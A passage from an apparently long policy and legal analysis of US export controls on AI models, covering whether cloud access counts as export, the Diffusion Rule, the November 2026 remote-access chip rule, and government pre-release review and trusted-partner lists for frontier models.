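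Even if a court accepted the argument, it would depend on how much a customer used the model. Someone who asks fifty coding questions a day does not get enough output for anyone to rebuild the model. The argument might support a licence requirement for bulk use or for rival laboratories' accounts, but not for every foreign person. Lutnick's letter also gave military intelligence as its reason, not copying.

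### How far courts would defer

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that courts tend to uphold export-control decisions and that Congress deliberately wrote ECRA broadly. Much of the commentary on the order overlooks that ECRA also protects the government by exempting Commerce's work under it from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people ordinarily use to challenge a federal agency. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on that exemption when it ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on a trade blacklist. The court left open claims that an agency had plainly exceeded its powers, but those are much harder to win than claims that the agency was wrong.

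Judges are most likely to defer to the government on questions such as how dangerous a model is. Whether "export" includes answering a prompt is a question of what a law means, which courts usually decide for themselves. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But it based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the government could argue that it does not help someone suing under ECRA. A challenger could have the better reading of "export" and still lose because the government's reading was not clearly forbidden.

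### Whether the cited powers reach every foreign person

Suppose that using a model is an export. Commerce would still need a rule that requires a licence for it, and Lutnick cited two.

The military-intelligence ground in his letter comes from BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. The rule lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports" that might reach military-intelligence users from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. It covers these users "wherever located", which gives the government an argument for a worldwide ban. Russian military intelligence could open an account through a front company in Paris, for example, so an export to France might reach it.

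Using section 744.22 to restrict every foreign person is harder to justify. Commerce normally uses is-informed letters for dealings with specific counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The rest of the section is also poorly suited to a worldwide ban. An applicant must tell BIS everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS then reviews the application with a presumption of denial. A Canadian software developer would have nothing to report but would still face that presumption.

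The only intelligence services the section covers are those of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A separate section covers other government intelligence services, so the provision that Lutnick cited does not apply to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency that American prosecutors have repeatedly linked to hacking.

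His other authority was 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA. FindLaw's text of it allows "interim controls (such as by informing a person that a license is required...)", so Congress expressly approved using a letter. But the controls apply to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires an interagency process with a period for public comment. On the plain reading, an interim control fills the time between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule, so BIS could not use one to skip identification.

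Kessler argued in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but that concerns how BIS issues letters and does not answer this point. A November 2018 Commerce notice named AI and machine learning as possible emerging technologies, so Commerce might argue that it identified AI then. But the notice asked the public how to define the technologies worth controlling, which is an early step in identifying them.

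Commerce can also control some activities that involve no export. Congress amended ECRA in December 2022 to let BIS control what Americans do, anywhere, "relating to specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services", as BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) explains. BIS had already written rules on Americans' support for foreign military intelligence under an earlier version of the law, and in 2024 it proposed extending them to more military and intelligence users. In its 2009 cloud opinion, BIS similarly wrote that a provider whose service was outside the EAR would still need a licence if it knew the service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

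A rule of this kind could forbid Anthropic to serve Russian military intelligence without anyone having to decide what an export is. It would not affect the engineer in Lyon. It would also catch few spies because, like the 2009 restriction, it would depend on what the provider knew, and intelligence officers do not open accounts under their own names.

### Published material and the speech objection

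The EAR exclude technology and software that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (15 CFR 734.7) gives examples that include open subscriptions and public websites. Harvard Law Review calls this exclusion a plausible defense for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was on general sale. The defense looks weak for the model itself, because subscribers received answers while Anthropic kept the weights and software private. The exclusion fits answers that repeat textbook material better, further reducing the number of answers that could count as controlled technology.

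A developer that posts its model's weights for anyone to download has a strong claim that they are no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the regulations in 2016, one commenter called posting on the internet a "loophole" and another warned of deliberate abuse, but the bureau confirmed the exclusion for material published online anyway. Under existing law, a company can have fewer obligations if it gives its model to everyone, including foreign armies, than if it guards the model and sells access.

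Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as one way the regulations protect free access to information. A more direct constitutional objection is that licensing a model restricts speech. This objection grew out of lawsuits that programmers brought in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his code was expression and that the export licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes a speaker get permission in advance. The judges objected to the wide discretion it gave officials. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules before they decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought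 by a law professor, the appeals court in Cincinnati also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government could still regulate code for what it does when run if it had a strong enough reason.

US officials let Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption source code but not a disk with the same code, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the distinction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still make it, covering encryption source code in electronic form but not a printed listing of the same code. In *Milling the F/Loss*, Zeitouni (2022) describes the later treatment of free and open-source software as an attempt to force it into a framework that doesn't fit.

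These cases give Anthropic limited support, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code they had written, while Anthropic keeps its code secret and sells answers that nobody wrote in the ordinary sense. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, but foreign residents of the United States can, so the student in Boston would make a better plaintiff than the engineer in Lyon.

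The reasoning about discretion in Bernstein's case applies best here. Lutnick required a licence without stating what an applicant had to show to get one. The requirement also covered every subject that people ask a model about, so someone translating poems lost access along with anyone looking for attack code. A judge who treated answers as speech would probably ask why a narrower rule would not have worked. The government would reply that it was controlling a hacking tool and had no interest in restricting translation.

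Section 4817, the statute that Lutnick cited, bars Commerce from using it to control anything described in 50 USC 1702(b), the IEEPA provision that protects "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's contrast between the EAR and IEEPA on this point therefore does not hold for controls made under section 4817.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. Its product ran on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, arguing that a company cannot win back competitive ground lost during a suspension.

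Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that using a model through the cloud is not a release. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to ask it to halt enforcement during the case.

Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls, before any judge had ruled. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

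The next challenger may face the same problem. The June order lasted 18 days, and Legion needed 11 of them to file. The company that receives such a letter has the clearest right to sue, but it has reasons not to. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. It stayed out of Legion's case and, when reporters asked about the case, pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Commerce can therefore use its reading of "export" again without having defended it before a judge.

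### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would make much of this argument unnecessary. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Mayer Brown still described the legislation as pending at the end of June 2026.

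The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. It defines the term as access to a controlled item "by a foreign person through a network connection", from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That describes the engineer in Lyon, and also the student in Boston if the model runs in Virginia. Anthropic could still argue that customers reach a service and not the item behind it, but the bill's reference to "use of the item" would make that argument hard to win.

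The sponsors were thinking mainly about chips. Chinese companies could rent computing power in foreign data centres that used American chips those companies could not lawfully buy. Latham & Watkins quotes Dave McCormick, a Senate sponsor, as saying that under current law "the Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority to require a license" in such cases. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power.

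That is useful but not strong evidence for a challenger. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and a bill that has cleared only one chamber does not change the law. The Senate version also differs from the House's. According to Latham & Watkins, it mentions remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking or abusive surveillance. That wording might cover a distiller, who uses one model to train another. It would not cover a hacker who only wants attack code, unless the rest of the definition did.

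If the House bill became law, BIS would still have to write rules about which items it covered, who needed a licence and how officials would judge applications. The Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. The bill would not fix the June order's other defects, because section 744.22 would still concern particular countries' military intelligence and section 4817 would still require an identified technology.

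The bill could also become law as part of an annual defence bill, without its own Senate vote. Congress enacted ECRA in the defence bill for fiscal 2019, and the amendment on Americans' support for foreign intelligence services in the one for fiscal 2023.

### What a regular listing would require

Commerce could also put models on its control list, as the Biden administration did with some weights in category 4E091. Mayer Brown suggests starting with the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items the government wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. Under section 742.6 of the EAR, Commerce, Defense and State must agree that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control. The listing lasts a year, and BIS can normally extend it for two more if the United States has proposed the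 same control to its partners in the relevant international export control group.

Commerce has used the category for AI before. In January 2020 it listed a narrow type of software that helps train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada.

The difficult part would be describing the item. An exporter has to be able to tell from a list entry whether its product is covered, and the 2020 entry made this possible by describing what the software did. For a general model, Commerce could use the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but tracks hacking ability only loosely. It could instead use a score on hacking tests, but then it would have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off, and update the threshold as ordinary models caught up. A published entry would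 at least apply to every developer whose model met it, which would answer much of the complaint that Commerce had singled out Anthropic.

Harvard Law Review considers a listing as a possible way around the "export" problem. Listing a model would only partly solve it, because a list entry determines which exports need a licence, and somebody still has to export the item. BIS could try to expand its definition of "export" to include remote use, and ECRA lets it do so without the usual public comment period, but a challenger would then argue that only Congress can extend the definition that far. Unless BIS or Congress changes the definition, BIS's reasoning from 2014 would let a listed model answer prompts from Lyon without a licence, except where an answer was itself controlled technology.

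## Diffusion rules: licensing weights and reaching remote use through chips

Commerce had put AI models on its control list once before the June order. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad and capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The government never enforced it, and on 19 November 2026 BIS removed most of it from the regulations. The replacement attaches conditions to chips, limiting which customers a foreign data centre may serve. Both times, BIS had to deal with people like the engineer in Lyon, who use American technology without ever receiving it.

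### Three groups of countries

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, and running one requires its weights. For this reason, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send either the chips or the weights anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement according to the destination.

| | 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Everyone else |
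| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | No licence, if the buyer certifies how it will use them | Licence, normally refused (as before) | Licence, normally granted until the country reaches its cap |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | No licence, if the recipient meets security conditions | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused, except for secure sites of companies based in a partner country |

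The third group was very large. It included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India and Mexico.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in American chip rules. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. BIS seems to have based the rule's limits on the H100, because they convert to round numbers of H100s. A country in the third group could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or 50,000 H100s. One buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or 1,700 H100s.

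A company that passed a security review could go well beyond the national cap. Its own limit in each country rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, which BIS thought would keep the company about a year behind the largest training clusters. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its national cap doubled. The rule also limited where approved companies could build, and American ones had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

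### The licence for weights

The new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed would take about four months to do that many. BIS chose training compute as a proxy for ability because the two tend to rise together. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so requiring licences for them would have achieved nothing.

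BIS exempted open-weight models because it knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Those benefits included letting researchers test models for dangers and small firms adapt them for uses such as translation. BIS also let developers fine-tune an open model, within limits, without making the result subject to export controls.

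The exemption also affected closed models. A closed model needed no licence if it was less capable than the best open one, since a spy would have no reason to steal a weaker model than anyone could download. BIS did not require the best open model to be American, so a Chinese laboratory that published a strong model would have freed American developers from the licence for any weaker closed model. As open models improved, the licence would have covered only the few closed models still ahead of them.

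BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreigners trained abroad. American law has long covered some foreign goods made with American technology, through foreign direct product rules. BIS treated the chips in a foreign data centre as part of a factory and the weights as the factory's product. An Indian company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Singapore, even if no American had worked on the model. Further training on non-American chips would not have removed the requirement.

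The rule restricted foreign staff much less than the June 2026 order did. It did not require a licence for deemed exports of weights to employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, so an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa would have kept her access.

### Why BIS left API use alone

BIS deliberately chose not to restrict the use of models through an API. It wrote that a strategy focused on where weights and large clusters are located would let people everywhere keep using the best models through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It argued that restricting the export of weights while leaving APIs open would give users around the world the benefits and reduce the danger. BIS also expected American companies to keep copies of their models abroad so that they could serve approved foreign customers well.

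BIS worried that a single leak of weights to a terrorist group would be impossible to undo, whereas a provider can close the account of a customer who misuses an API.

The conditions for approved data centres stated even more explicitly that API access, and renting out chips for inference (running an already trained model), "are not prohibited". The text is from CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, in a version it had checked for updates on 26 August 2026. Either activity would become prohibited only if the US government put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. BIS had thus considered the possibility of restricting API use, and had promised not to treat foreign data centres worse than American ones if it did.

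This is good evidence of what officials intended in 2025, but weaker evidence about the law, because a statement that a rule adds no restrictions does not concede that BIS lacks the power to add them. The danger had also changed by June 2026. The officials who wrote the Diffusion Rule were mostly worried about someone stealing a model, whereas Mythos could produce working attack code for anyone who reached it with its safeguards down. The June order targeted the channel that the earlier rule had treated as safe.

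The Diffusion Rule did restrict one kind of remote use, renting chips to train a model. Buyers who used the exception for partner countries had to certify that they would not rent any company from outside the partner group enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. A data centre in Amsterdam could let a Brazilian firm query a leading model but not train one.

### Dropped before it took effect

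Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

BIS did not repeal the rule for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph containing the older licence requirement for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so an exporter might reasonably have thought that BIS had suspended that requirement too. BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 telling exporters to keep applying for those licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*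 (2026) explains that the requirement survived the suspension because it predates the Diffusion Rule.

The delay also meant that the regulations still contained a licence requirement for weights, under 4E091, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but he relied on other powers. Using 4E091 would have meant enforcing a rule that his department had disowned, and Anthropic's customers would have kept their access because the rule covered only weights.

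When BIS repealed the rule, it deleted 4E091 and most of the licence exceptions. It kept one exception for chip manufacturing, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The control list now has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody can say whether its caps would have slowed China or its licence requirement would have kept any weights safe. The episode does show how officials tried to define a dangerous model and how strongly buyers objected to a system that ranked them.

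### Conditions on chips sold to China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China and Macau, and had them judge each application separately. The seller may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

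One condition, set out in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to check its customers' identities and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, including those barred under part 744 of the EAR. Part 744 contains the restrictions on military-intelligence users that Lutnick cited against Anthropic. A Chinese cloud company that buys the chips therefore promises an American agency that it will deny the Chinese military remote access to them.

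BIS would struggle to check that promise. Its officials would have to find out who logs on to machines in Chinese data centres run by companies that answer to the Chinese government, and their main penalty would be to refuse the next shipment. That penalty would deter a buyer who still wants American chips, but it would weaken as Chinese manufacturers catch up.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, BIS's cloud opinions left Chinese companies largely free to rent abroad the advanced American chips they could not lawfully buy. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, became the best-known example. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

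BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap by regulating chip exports according to their end use, without treating the rental itself as an export. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

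Suppose an American firm sells 2,000 advanced chips to an operator in Osaka who has only Japanese customers. The sale needs no licence under this section. A year later the operator rents 1,000 of them to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company. The operator now needs an American licence, even though the chips have not moved, because the EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who played no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the requirement. For many other goods, the finished product falls outside the EAR if its share of American content is small enough, but BIS has removed that allowance here.

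The restrictions depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. Some news coverage misreported this, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which describes limits on data centres in countries under American arms embargoes.

Operators already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS judges applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat.

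A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### How many chips the threshold allows

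A "significant" amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips involved. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. Newer chips have higher TPP, so an operator reaches the limit with fewer of them.

Running continuously at peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model. A Chinese laboratory could not train a leading model with so few chips, but it could still do substantial training. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same speed, 760 chips would complete that run in about five months.

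BIS counts data centres together if their operators have networked them to share work as one system. This should stop an operator from splitting a single training cluster into smaller sites on paper. It does less to stop a customer who rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies. That customer would find it hard to train one model across the three sites but could easily answer users' questions from them, because each question can go to whichever site is free.

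### Whether selling answers counts as providing compute

A Thai subsidiary of a Chinese company might rent no chips but send prompts to a model running in Tokyo. Chips there process each prompt for the subsidiary, and the new section covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" such a company.

Those words are broad enough to include the subsidiary. BIS also says it is worried about computing power used for "training or running" advanced models. The exemption for recommender systems would be unnecessary if running a finished model could not count as using compute.

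The exemption is less helpful than it looks, though, because an online shop typically runs its own recommender on rented chips. The Diffusion Rule listed renting chips for training, renting them for inference and API access as separate activities. Officials who wanted to restrict API access in 2026 could have used those terms, and "computing power" is an odd name for the answers a model returns. With API access, the provider rather than the subsidiary decides which chips to use and what runs on them. BIS's earlier cloud opinions do not settle this, since they addressed whether a service was an export, while section 744.24 concerns what an exported chip is for. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows those opinions considerably but does not, on its face, overturn them entirely. The narrower reading, which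 leaves API customers out, seems more natural, but a cautious operator with a large Chinese-owned customer would want BIS to confirm it.

Even on the broad reading, few API customers would reach the threshold. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns that involved 16 million exchanges. If each exchange had taken up the whole capacity of an H100 for ten seconds, which is probably an overestimate because providers process many requests at once, the campaigns would have occupied 760 chips for about two and a half days, or about 30 chips for two months. A hacker looking for one piece of attack code would use far less. A limit on computing power depends on how much a customer uses, which has little to do with how dangerous the answers are.

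The new section clearly covers a Chinese developer that rents foreign chips to offer its own model. If a Chinese laboratory serves customers in Southeast Asia from a rented data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the data centre's operator will need a licence once the laboratory uses more than about 760 H100s. So the rule may limit where Chinese companies can sell AI services more than it limits which American services they can use.

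Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as computing power in foreign data centres. It therefore seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, could cover that case.

### Early criticism

Republicans on the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule. The committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the chairman, John Moolenaar, calling it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the government's capacity to enforce the rule, its compliance costs and the choice of countries.

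The Megaspeed case gives some grounds for the doubts about enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then waited months to add the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, although Bessent and others were pressing it to act. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after the affair became public.

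BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to answer exporters' questions about the rule, process the licences and investigate violations. It issued the rule without prior notice or comment, so operators got their first formal chance to object after the rule took effect, in a comment period that runs until 19 January 2027.

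Much of the burden falls on operators, who must establish who ultimately owns each large customer, including through indirect holdings, and keep checking as ownership and use change. Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether data centres that served Chinese companies before November were acting lawfully. Operators who relied on BIS's cloud opinions have good reason to complain if officials now treat that past business as a violation.

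The five-country list leaves out most of the countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped, and a smuggler blocked in Malaysia can try a country that is not on it. But the Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and export penalties against any government that tolerates evasion. The test for Chinese-owned customers also applies in every foreign country. The list mainly lets officials inspect a shipment before it leaves, when they would otherwise have to rely on a foreign operator's word about its customers.

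Politics may weaken the rule more than its wording does. BIS released it days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and case-by-case licensing lets officials offer approvals in negotiations. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle, partly because of fear of Chinese retaliation. It estimates that in 2027 the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms if it enforced its controls firmly, and 6 times as much otherwise. The estimate combines the limits on remote access with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, so it does not isolate the effect of the November rule.

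## Government review before release and lists of approved users

The November rule makes foreign data centres screen their customers, but for models that American companies host themselves, the government has relied mostly on arrangements with the developers. Officials test a model before release, and the developer then gives a short list of approved users access before everyone else. Congress has not passed a law on any of this. The arrangements depend on an executive order that calls them voluntary, and on the companies' knowledge of what happened to Anthropic in June.

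### Executive Order 14409

Government testing of unreleased models was routine by the spring of 2026. On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing so, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

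Meanwhile, the White House was drafting its own order. The Next Web reports that the draft required a 90-day review before release, and that President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. In the same 60 days the agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

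- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the actual wording, the 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, though law firms and reporters often describe them as a review before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the model can stay with those partners before the public gets it.

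Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later cited this as a bar on any such requirement, but Trump denied only that section 3 creates a licensing power. The order left Commerce free to use its powers under other laws, which it did ten days later against Anthropic. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls the June controls "a stark contradiction" of the order, and they do contradict its spirit.

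Trump also gave CAISI no role, although the order has the agencies consult its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The main judgement about a model therefore moved from a civilian testing body to the NSA. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a good hacking tool. Developers can ask for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but the order does not specify the terms.

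### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Three days later the White House showed the framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's scope comes from three people who spoke anonymously to Politico for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). They said that it concentrates on the top models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and does not apply to open-weight models. The agencies may have exempted these because they recognized that a Chinese laboratory would not submit its models to the NSA. But the exemption means that a developer faces less scrutiny for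 publishing weights, which it can never recall, than for hosting a model it can switch off. Open models were still behind the best American ones in August, and the exemption will matter more if they catch up.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. This differs slightly from Forlini's account of who attended on 4 August, though the two could both be true if a few small companies were there. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House's cyber office then withheld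 all 30 records (60 pages) that a plaintiff had sought under the Freedom of Information Act, citing national security among its reasons, according to *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026). Trump's order makes the hacking benchmark classified but does not require the framework to be secret.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how officials have applied the framework to models released since August. Some version of the partner system was clearly running by September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that demand for "trusted partner" membership was strong but that companies had little understanding of how it worked. The best evidence of how officials choose users comes from three lists that predate the framework.

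### Anthropic's list for the April model

Anthropic ran the first list itself. The 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing, counting Anthropic, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that the partners and the software organisations that joined them could scan their code. The criterion was loose but public. An organisation qualified if many people depended on its software.

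On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced a much larger second round. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 150 new organisations were joining, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements, and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new members came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

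Anthropic added roughly 50 organisations without officials' prior approval. If this round included them, they made up about a third of it, which helps explain why the government wanted control of the next list.

### Commerce's annex for Mythos 5

The government had the final say over which organisations were listed in the annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June. Lutnick did not say why he trusted them. Anthropic was slightly more specific, describing them as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (quoted by Mayer Brown).

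A Glasswing member had an agreement with Anthropic, whereas an organisation in the annex had an exemption from a legal ban. Only Lutnick could extend or withdraw the exemption, and it mattered for only four days, until the controls ended. After that, foreign partners had no list to apply to.

### OpenAI's list for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and was planning an open launch when the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked it to start with a small group. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

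The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Together, these accounts suggest that OpenAI proposed names and officials could refuse them. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected this much government control, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government published criteria for choosing the companies.

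OpenAI expected to admit more companies the following week. CAISI tested the model, although the order did not mention CAISI, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and others, but did not say what they were (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

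### How voluntary the arrangement is

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Legally, the official was right, because no law required OpenAI to wait.

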